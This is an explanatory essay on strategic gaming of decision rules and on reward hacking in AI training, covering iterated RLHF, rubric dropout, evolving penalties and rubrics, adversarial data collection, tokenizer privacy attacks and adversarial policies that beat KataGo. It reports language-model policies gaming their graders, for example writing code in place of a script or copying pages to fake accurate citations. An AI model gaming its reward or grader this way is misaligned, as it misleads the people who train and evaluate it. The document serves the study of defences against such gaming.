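The lender with 100 applicants shows why a stable rule may not be the best one. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 50, later learns which of the approved people were qualified, and changes the threshold only if that would have reduced its mistakes on the latest data. In the first round, eleven people report a score of exactly 50, and only one of them is qualified. Rejecting all eleven would have avoided ten mistakes and added one, so the lender raises the threshold to 51. The applicants with true scores from 41 to 50 then fake a score of 51. The lender finds that nine of the people with that score are unqualified and two are qualified, so it raises the threshold again.

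This continues until the threshold reaches 55. Of the eleven people at 55, six are now qualified and five are not, so rejecting them all would cause more mistakes than it prevents. The lender keeps the threshold at 55 and approves five unqualified people in every later round. A threshold of 60 would lead to no mistakes, because the qualified people would add a few more points and the unqualified ones would give up. The lender can't learn this from its data, which come from people responding to a threshold of 55. It can tell who would be rejected at a higher threshold if nobody reacted, but not how people would react.

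Retraining could lead the lender away from the best threshold. When the threshold is 60, everyone with a true score between 50 and 59 reports 60, so nobody reports a score in the fifties. On those data, thresholds of 50 and 60 are equally accurate. If the lender switched to 50 to reduce the burden on applicants, ten unqualified people would be approved in the next round. Björkegren and colleagues likewise note that, with their method, a standard rule trained on data from a robust rule may differ from the robust rule and be open to gaming again.

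In a simulation of repeated retraining, set in an artificial case designed to make gaming very harmful, the rule alternated between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to fake. The first rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data but about 4,200 once people responded to it. The second had an error of 1.9 on the gamed data but about 1,500 in use, and the third was nearly the same as the first. The rule was still changing after 1,000 rounds. A robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

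Simulated retraining gave less dramatic results with the costs measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained rules were nearly as accurate as the robust ones. Further rounds made them less accurate again, slightly for income but much more for intelligence, where the rule eventually did worse than before any retraining. Training on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, reduced the swings in the artificial case but still gave a worse rule than anticipating the gaming. These comparisons favour the robust method, because the simulated people behave as its model assumes. If people found a trick that the model left out, retraining could correct for it once it showed up in the data, while a fixed robust rule could not.

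A designer can also decide in advance when to react. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, study organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data and may try to raise their scores without improving the model. They calculate when warning signs of gaming should lead the server that combines the organisations' work to switch to a different rule for combining it. They also account for the risk that honest participants may leave if the reaction is too strong. So far the evidence for these switching rules comes only from simulations.

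### Who moves first

In Hardt's game, the designer moves first and people respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on how often each side updates. If an email company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers have time to find the messages that best get past it. The company is then the leader and should choose a filter that will still work after they adapt. But if it retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their messages once a week, the filter adjusts to each new message well before the spammers change it again. The spammers then become the leaders, because they do better by anticipating how the filter will adjust.

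Zrnic and colleagues prove that letting the population lead can be better for both sides. In a one-dimensional version of their example, each person has a true feature x, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and their outcome is x plus noise. Everyone can add up to B to their feature and wants as high a prediction as possible. The designer predicts the outcome by multiplying the reported feature by a weight θ. If everyone adds m, the best weight is

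θ = 1/(1 + m²)

so more faking leads the designer to trust the feature less. People gain θm on average from faking.

Suppose B is 3. If the designer leads, people add the full 3 whatever positive weight it chooses, so it protects itself by setting the weight at only 0.1. If the population leads, people know that more faking will lower the weight. If they add m, they gain m/(1 + m²), which is largest when m is 1, so they add only 1 and the designer responds with a weight of 0.5.

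| Who leads | Amount added | Weight | Designer's avoidable loss | People's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Population | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The avoidable loss is half the average squared error, excluding the part due to noise. If B is 1 or less, people add all they can in either case, and the order makes no difference.

The size of this benefit depends on the simple form of the rule. Everyone adds the same amount, so a designer who could also subtract a constant from each prediction would remove the whole error and have no reason to prefer either order. The same paper has a similar result for a classification rule when only people with a negative label can fake, and subtracting a constant would not fully correct for that faking. In its simulations of that case with B at 2, both sides did better with the population leading when 10% or 50% of people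 had a positive label. With 90%, or with B at 1, the order made no difference. In the example of the 100 applicants, a lender that leads with a threshold of 60 makes no mistakes, so it could not do better by following.

The proof that the slower side leads also requires that one side update much more often than the other and that the designer know how quickly people adapt. Both sides' losses must be well behaved, and each side must have a single best response to anything the other does. People must also learn from experience to choose what is best for them once the designer has reacted.

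That last condition is hard to meet in a large population, because one person's faking has little effect on the next rule, so people would have to act, or at least learn, as a group. If everyone in the example ignored their own small effect, each would add 3, the designer would respond with a weight of 0.1, and both sides would get the worse result again, however often the designer retrained.

When people act as a group, they may use their lead against the designer. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers for ride-hailing companies, whose pricing algorithms raise fares quickly when few drivers are available. This quick reaction let some drivers push fares up by agreeing to log off together, waiting for the increase, and then logging back on.

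## Does changing the reward during AI training prevent reward hacking?

In experiments so far, changing the reward during training has delayed or reduced reward hacking but has not ended it. Developers who train a language model can change the reward and decide how often the policy updates, whereas ride-hailing drivers decide for themselves how to respond to a pricing algorithm.

An early experiment showed that the timing of feedback matters. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person, or a program that knew the true score, compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. A reward predictor learned from these comparisons, and the agent trained on the predictor's scores while the judge kept comparing new clips. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons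 at the start, the agents did poorly and sometimes behaved oddly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless, repetitive rallies. The predictor had learned from clips of untrained agents, which revealed only part of the true reward. Both versions used about 5,500 comparisons in the Atari games, so the difference came from when the judge made them.

A changing reward can also make learning harder, because a policy that has settled on one way of acting may not try enough alternatives to find those that earn more under the new reward. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted a setting that encourages varied behaviour.

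### Retraining the reward model

Developers of language models often retrain the reward model in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how well this works. Each of their rounds had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A judge picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from the judge's choices.
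4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the new reward model.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the judge in place of people, as the gold model did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the other reward models had 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated almost every configuration eight times.

They had to decide what to carry over from one round to the next.

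| Choice | Options | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward model | The latest, a combination of all the models' scores, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The original, the last round's, or a blend | The original was most reliable |

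In the first round, the judge's score showed the usual rise and fall, becoming negative once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted training from the original policy kept a positive score even at large divergences, regardless of which comparisons the reward model had learned from.

A reward model trained only on the fourth round's comparisons prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first round's model. Fresh comparisons therefore help even if the total does not grow. Pooling comparisons from all rounds did better still, mainly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, pooling also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons, so part of its advantage probably comes from having more data.

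Combining old and new reward models was a poor substitute for pooling when the models were small. When they had 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest of all the models' scores worked much better, and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model on every answer, so they need more compute with each round.

Restarting from the original policy discards what the policy has learned, both useful and harmful. Policies that continued from the last round went past the peak in the judge's score again in the second round and never recovered. Their average score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long training making the policy's answers too uniform, which leaves little variety for further training to select from. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but blending did not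 fix the worst runs. A better reward model may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one.

Most configurations gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Average scores also made the reward model look more reliable than it was. The full distribution of its scores became more like the judge's early in each round, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. The reward model learns from answers by the previous round's policy, so it is always one round behind the policy that trains on it.

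These were small models, and the judge was right by definition. Human judges make mistakes and disagree, so the same number of human comparisons might correct less.

### Scoring each step on a random part of the rubric

Retraining requires new judgements, but a designer can also vary the reward using only the criteria that already exist. In *Rubric Dropout*, each training step leaves out a random share of a rubric's criteria and scores the answer on the rest:

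R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. An answer that meets three of six equally weighted criteria scores 50% on the full rubric. If a step leaves out three criteria at random, the same answer can score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The policy learns through a common method called GRPO, which writes 16 answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An answer's "advantage" is

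Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If each answer had its own random criteria, a weak answer could win by getting an easier draw. All 16 answers therefore share one draw, and the draw changes at the next step.

The researchers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on separate benchmarks. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

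The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Criteria left out | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria left out, the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping early would have helped more, because the best policy from the ordinary science run scored ten points higher than the dropout run's later average. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't check the policy often enough to know when to stop.

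Leaving out criteria at random, or dropout, hardly changes the policy's objective. If every criterion has the same chance of counting, every answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, and dividing by σ roughly cancels that factor. The researchers suggest that dropout works by adding noise. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both have an expected lead of 5 points. But the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 5, because it is either 0 or 10, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.6. A noisier signal slows learning, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement.

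The researchers offer this only as an intuition. If it is right, dropout should mainly delay hacking, and the scores are consistent with that. In longer runs, with two passes through the training data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only one step out of eight, so the policy can still earn the reward most of the time. The researchers therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together. Leaving out too many criteria is also harmful. With about 60% of the medical criteria missing, the average score from the stronger judge was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

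Almost all of these results come from single runs. The researchers trained only the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria left out twice. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the gain in the first run may have been luck. Block dropout did better than ordinary dropout in one pair of these runs and worse in the other. The seven-point gain on science questions is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between the two repeated runs, but it also depends on one run of each kind.

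### Penalising bad habits as they appear

Random omission cannot discourage a habit that no criterion mentions. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, propose a method called Dynalize, which looks for such habits during training. It keeps the reward model and subtracts a fixed amount for each bad habit in an answer:

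rₜ(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σ hⱼ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and hⱼ is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 if not. The sum covers the habits on the list at step t, and the penalty λ is 0.5. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 1.4, but the first shows two listed habits and the second shows none. The first answer's reward drops to 1.0, below the second's 1.4.

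Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others. It can add one item to a list of penalties if it finds the same flaw in answers to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list. A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it. The search for new penalties runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

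Baldo and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a model played a counsellor talking to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, a model wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for fiction.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training | Reward model's score late in training |
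|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Fiction | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Fiction | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Penalties raised the best benchmark score and nearly prevented the later decline. Stopping the ordinary run early would not have matched them, because its best score was lower. The reward model gave its highest scores to the policies that did worse on the benchmarks.

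Many of the habits would be harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. In the fiction task, the share of reasoning texts naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

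The method can only react to habits that have already appeared. "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered it. Waiting too long could make a penalty useless, because training compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If 99% of answers share a habit and the answers are independent, then in about 85% of groups of 16, every answer will have it. In those groups, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, so it has no effect.

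GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient in the counselling benchmark and judged the results, which could have biased the scores. Baldo and colleagues had two other AI models judge the same counselling conversations, and both found an advantage for Dynalize at least as large as GLM 5.2 had. They did not check the fiction scores this way. About half of the improvement in counselling came from one of the benchmark's five categories, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The other four, including clinical accuracy, improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The evidence is therefore strongest that Dynalize reduces repetitive style.

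The researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons, each between a high-scoring answer with none of the listed habits and an answer to the same prompt with at least one. They trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. It was about as accurate on test comparisons as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). But when they trained a policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the policy's habits were new, so correcting the known errors had left others that the policy could exploit.

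Baldo and colleagues' result is less encouraging than Wolf and colleagues', but the two are compatible. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on comparisons that targeted habits an AI model had identified. Wolf and colleagues retrained three times and had a judge pick the better of two new answers, so their comparisons could also correct errors that nobody had identified. They still found some over-optimisation at the end.

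Training on longer conversations did not prevent reward hacking either. Baldo and colleagues trained another policy on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included any repetition by the policy, which might have lowered the policy's score. The benchmark score still peaked and then declined when training included no penalties, and many of the same habits appeared.

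### Rubrics that change with the policy

Developers can also rewrite a rubric while the policy trains on it, partly to fill gaps in rubrics that reward content but rarely penalise mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky, and an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about what dissolves in acid gets the same 9 points. The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria, which can describe errors as well as useful features.

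*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a separate language model searches for information on each question and writes criteria that stay in use throughout. At each training step, this second model reads several of the reports and the pages they drew on, then adds new criteria. Some reward useful information that appears in only one report. Others penalise tricks, such as copying web pages word for word to make the citations look accurate.

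The list would soon become too long, so the method removes added criteria on which all reports score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. This focuses the reward on differences between reports, but it can also remove a penalty for a trick that every report uses. *Rubric Dropout* reports that a method that put more weight on the criteria with the most varied verdicts averaged 27.0 late in the medical run, below the 28.2 of an unchanged rubric. The researchers suggest that such weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. They tested a simplified version of the method in one run, so the result does not show that DR Tulu's selection has the same problem.

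Reinforcement learning with rubrics that changed during training raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's much more expensive research tool scored 64.9. These scores show that a small model can do well with this kind of training, but not how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Does a changing rubric need a good example?

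A model that rewrites criteria has to recognise when an answer is gaming them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that this is difficult without an example of an honest answer. They had GPT-4.1 answer about 10,000 prompts, then chose about 9,000 answers that two other AI models had both accepted. During training, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the example answer for that prompt, because training reinforces the highest-scoring answer most.

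If the judge decides that the top answer is gaming a criterion, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one with a veto. An answer that fails a veto criterion gets a reward of zero, however well it does on the others. For example, one prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric checked only that the answer was "a script", and the policy wrote Python code. Comparison with the example answer, a real broadcast script, revealed the problem, and the judge added a criterion that ruled out computer code. If the judge finds no gaming, it makes the rubric more demanding, based on the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

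The table compares some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. InfoBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard uses difficult open-ended requests.

| Training | InfoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| OnlineRubrics | 79.0 | 3.2 |
| Repairs and vetoes, no example answer | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Repairs and vetoes, with example answer | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Full method | 83.9 | 10.7 |

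Changing the rubric without giving the judge an example answer led to worse results than a fixed rubric on InfoBench, but better results on Arena-Hard. Judging errors may explain the worse results, since people agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about gaming when it had an example answer, but only 67.1% when it did not. A wrong decision is especially harmful when the new criterion carries a veto, because it can reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

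Li and colleagues also tracked the policy over 300 steps, using another AI model to judge whether its answers were better than the example answers. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With the full method, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300, and three separate runs gave almost identical results. Because the example answers had shaped the rubrics, the researchers also compared the policy with a model that had played no part in training. The policy's win rate against that model rose from 30% to 69% over the same period.

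This is better evidence of lasting improvement than the single runs of most other studies, but 300 steps is a short test. A revised rubric takes effect only when training returns to the same prompt, about 94 steps later, so most prompts were scored with a revised rubric only about twice. The method also gives the policy indirect access to a stronger model's answers. Training the policy to imitate those answers raised its InfoBench score to 82.2, higher than its score after reinforcement learning with a fixed rubric, so some of the benefit may come from those answers rather than from revising the rubric. Each training step also took 41% longer than with a fixed rubric.

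Some of the repairs could happen before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI model to write bad answers that satisfy a rubric and another to revise the rubric to catch them. The revised rubric then stays fixed while the policy trains. These rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings. This method avoids the drawbacks of changing the reward during training, but it depends on the first model finding the same weaknesses that the policy will later find.

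### Can the evaluator and the policy go wrong together?

Most of these methods get their new information from other AI models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend towards rubrics that emerge from a model's own behaviour during training and develop along with it. Wang and colleagues warn that when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

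Suppose an AI judge tends to overrate confident answers. In the first round, the reward model learns this preference from the judge's choices, and the policy becomes more confident. In the second round, the policy writes two confident answers to each prompt, and the judge picks the more confident one. Retraining on these choices makes the reward model better at predicting the judge's scores, but nothing in the new data shows that the confidence is unjustified. The company that predicted its staff's sales calls had the same problem, since its prediction became exactly right even though half the calls were fake.

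Pooling old and new comparisons would not correct this error, because the judge's bias affects them all. Choosing criteria at random would not correct it either if the grader overrates confidence on every criterion. Comparisons by people could correct it, but only if they notice the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that reward models trained on human choices can also learn to favour an authoritative tone.

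An experiment that measures quality with an AI judge may not detect this kind of drift. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, the same judge supplied the comparisons and measured the results, so the improvement shows only that the reward model came to agree with that judge. *Rubric Dropout* used a stronger judge from a different company, which makes shared errors less likely. A constant bias in that judge could not make its score fall while the training grader's score rose. But its errors might change as the policy's answers change, and the two judges might miss the same flaws, so that both scores could rise while quality fell. A falling score from a separate judge is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a rising score is weaker evidence that there is none.

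People did little of the checking in these language-model experiments. Li and colleagues had people review 200 of the example answers, of which 199 passed, and 200 of the judge's decisions about gaming. These checks support the method's individual steps, but AI models produced the scores that tracked the policy's quality during training. Scores from experts would not necessarily be reliable. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI answers, even though they shared a rubric and had calibrated their use of it.

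## Do repeated rounds of attack and repair make a system robust?

Repeated rounds of attack and repair usually make a system harder to beat, but in the best-studied cases a newly trained attacker still beat it. A repaired system has only passed tests against attacks its designers knew about, and the next attacker can study the repair.

### Testing against known attacks

Suppose a spam filter blocks all 300 messages in a random sample of known spam. Its designers can be 95% confident that it would block at least 99% of similar messages. But if 1% get through, a spammer who tries 300 different messages has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then send it to everyone. A spammer who knows how the filter works will probably need fewer tries.

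Image classifiers have long had this problem. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. *Position* (2025) describes the sequence of attacks and defences. Early attacks changed the picture in a single step. After developers trained classifiers on pictures altered in this way, attackers switched to several smaller steps. A defence called defensive distillation countered those attacks until researchers found a way around it too. Each defence responded to a specific attack and usually gave little protection against others. Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, designed new attacks against defences that other researchers had published, and broke most of them.

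A privacy example from 2026 gives an idea of how far a fixed test can overstate a defence. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* studies tokenizers, which split text into short pieces (tokens) for a language model. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from sample text, and a rare string gets its own token only if it occurs often enough in that sample. So if the vocabulary contains an odd product name that appears mainly on one website, the sample probably included that website. The researchers tested an attack based on this idea on 4,133 websites, half of them from the sample. They measured its success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a random website from the sample higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

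Without a defence, the attack reached an AUC of 0.875 on the largest vocabulary. After the defender removed the most revealing tokens, the same attack reached only 0.548, hardly better than guessing. The attacker then adjusted the weight of each clue to suit the defended tokenizer, which raised the AUC to 0.653. Another attack measured how removing tokens changed the way the affected websites' text breaks into pieces, and this raised the AUC to 0.694. Judged by the fixed attack, the defence seemed to remove nearly 90% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, but an attacker who adapted could keep about half of it.

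Other defences had similar problems. Removing every token that occurred fewer than 64 times kept the AUC down to 0.609 at first, but it rose to 0.761 once the attacker adapted. Much heavier pruning lowered the AUC against an adaptive attacker to about 0.59, but removed some 115,000 tokens. Limiting how much each website could contribute worked well with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens (0.523) but not with one of 200,000 (0.725), so a small trial would also have been misleading.

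An adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because it covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Some researchers therefore try several adaptive attacks and report the worst result, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) does with two. Researchers also test language-model safeguards against both fixed and adaptive attackers, as in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training a model against an attacker that also keeps learning made adaptive attacks much less successful but did not stop them all.

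### Writing examples to fool a model that keeps changing

Designers can also repeatedly pay people to find a model's mistakes and then train the model on those mistakes. Researchers call this dynamic adversarial data collection. Earlier studies ran one to three rounds, but *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20.

Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that were either true or false according to it. One group wrote without a model. The other two groups saw how a model classified each sentence, and earned a bonus if they fooled it and other workers agreed with their label. One of these groups faced the same model throughout. For the other, the researchers retrained the model after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round.

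The researchers trained copies of the same starting model on each of the three sets of data and tested them on nearly 1,000 sentences that experts had written without using a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the data written against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, and the frozen-model data fell in between. All the differences were statistically significant. The best model was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people.

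| | No model | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that passed checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model could guess without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of a different, newer model trained on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Workers fooled the frozen model about equally often throughout, so they had little reason to try anything new. The updated model became harder to fool, and the sentences written against it became more complex from round to round. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard for a model to learn from, while a large set covers more of what the model needs to learn. The ordinary sentences were easier to learn from at first, but they contained more shortcuts, and a model could correctly predict three-quarters of their labels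 without being given the paragraph.

Each sentence in the updated-model group cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. It was probably still worth the money, because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off early, so buying twice as many ordinary sentences would have added little.

The improvement was also narrow. On two outside test sets, the models trained on all three kinds of data did about as well as the starting model, which had been trained on none of it. Over twenty rounds, the models had learned more about those ten paragraphs but showed no sign of reasoning better about others.

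In 2021, Kaushik and colleagues published a large randomised study of question answering that used a single round. According to Wallace and colleagues, the adversarial data improved accuracy only on tests that people had also written to fool a model. This fits the early rounds of the longer study, in which ordinary data did best. But the two studies used different tasks, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason their results differ.

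### Why later rounds may add little

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that three rounds can greatly reduce errors but that more rounds of the same kind may not help. In each round of its model, developers train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data, and annotators then find its mistakes. The next round's data give equal weight to the original data and to the mistakes of each earlier classifier. Finally, the classifiers vote on a yes-or-no answer for each case.

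If every classifier were perfect on its own training data, none would repeat an earlier one's mistakes. At most one of three could then be wrong about any case, so the majority would always be right. With imperfect classifiers, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three make the same mistake, which the following steps limit:

1. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all cases.
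2. Half of the second round's data are ordinary cases, and half are the first classifier's mistakes. To keep its overall error within ε, the second classifier can be wrong on at most 2ε of either half. The mistakes it shares with the first classifier therefore make up at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases.
3. The third round's data have three equal parts, so the third classifier can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first classifier and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second.

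The total is 11ε². If ε is 1%, three rounds reduce the error to at most 0.11%. If ε is 10%, the formula gives 11%, which is no improvement. The calculation also assumes that the original data represent the cases that matter. If the distribution shifts between the two, the limit rises by up to 8ε times a measure of the difference.

Later classifiers can repeat mistakes that earlier rounds fixed, because each earlier classifier's mistakes become a smaller share of the data. In round n, the data have n equal parts, so a classifier with a target overall error rate of ε can be wrong on up to nε of any one part. If ε is 1%, that limit is 3% in round 3 and 50% in round 50. By round 100, a classifier could repeat every mistake of one earlier classifier and still meet its target.

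Shirali and colleagues prove that no choice of weights or number of rounds guarantees an error below ε²/8. Their proof uses a case in which all the classifiers share a few rare mistakes. With ε at 1%, these might be one in 200 of each classifier's errors. The annotators find them every time, but they make up so little of the new data that the next classifier can get them all wrong and still stay within its 1% error limit. Voting cannot correct these mistakes because every classifier makes them.

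That is a worst case, so the researchers also ran simulations in which a program replaced the annotators by giving more weight to the examples a classifier got wrong. They used only examples that a similar model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In 100 runs with photographs and 50 with pairs of sentences, the average error of the vote never reached zero, however long the process continued. The models were tiny, with at most about 120,000 parameters, so larger ones might do better.

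Wrong or disputed labels make matters worse. Suppose 2% of cases have random labels, and a classifier is wrong on another 0.2%. It will also disagree with about half of the random labels, or 1% of all cases, so about five out of six of its apparent mistakes will be cases with random labels. If half of the next round's data consists of these apparent mistakes, about 43% of that data will have random labels, up from 2%. This leaves the next classifier with far fewer useful examples to learn from. Shirali and colleagues prove that random labels become concentrated in this way whenever their share is larger than ε, at least for a limited number of rounds.

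The researchers also propose a hierarchical design, which collects the mistakes of the vote as well as those of single classifiers. It has three blocks of three rounds, and each block ends with a vote. The second block starts with data that are half ordinary cases and half mistakes of the first block's vote. Mistakes that all three classifiers shared therefore rise from one in 200 cases to half of the starting data, so the next classifiers cannot reach a low error without handling them. The third block does the same with the mistakes of both earlier votes, and the final decision is the majority of the three votes. This reduces the error to order ε³. The researchers had hoped for ε⁴, but proved that the design cannot guarantee an error below ε³/2. The nine rounds of annotation must also run one after another, because annotators working on separate blocks in parallel might find the same mistakes.

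The theory proves only that later rounds can fail to help, so it is consistent with the results of Wallace and colleagues, whose models kept improving well after the third round. Wallace and colleagues also trained one model on all the data instead of taking a vote. They stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off. Reward models retrained in rounds also gained little after the third round, though that experiment differed too much from the theory to test it.

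### New opponents for Go programs

The sentence-writing study measured average accuracy on a fixed test. Go programs allow a harder test, because researchers can train a new opponent against each repaired version. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. The adversaries had access to the neural network's output for any position, but not to its internal settings.

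The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

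A new adversary trained against the repaired version found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 96% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

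In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training against the repaired versions, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, with a slight variation on the cyclic attack.

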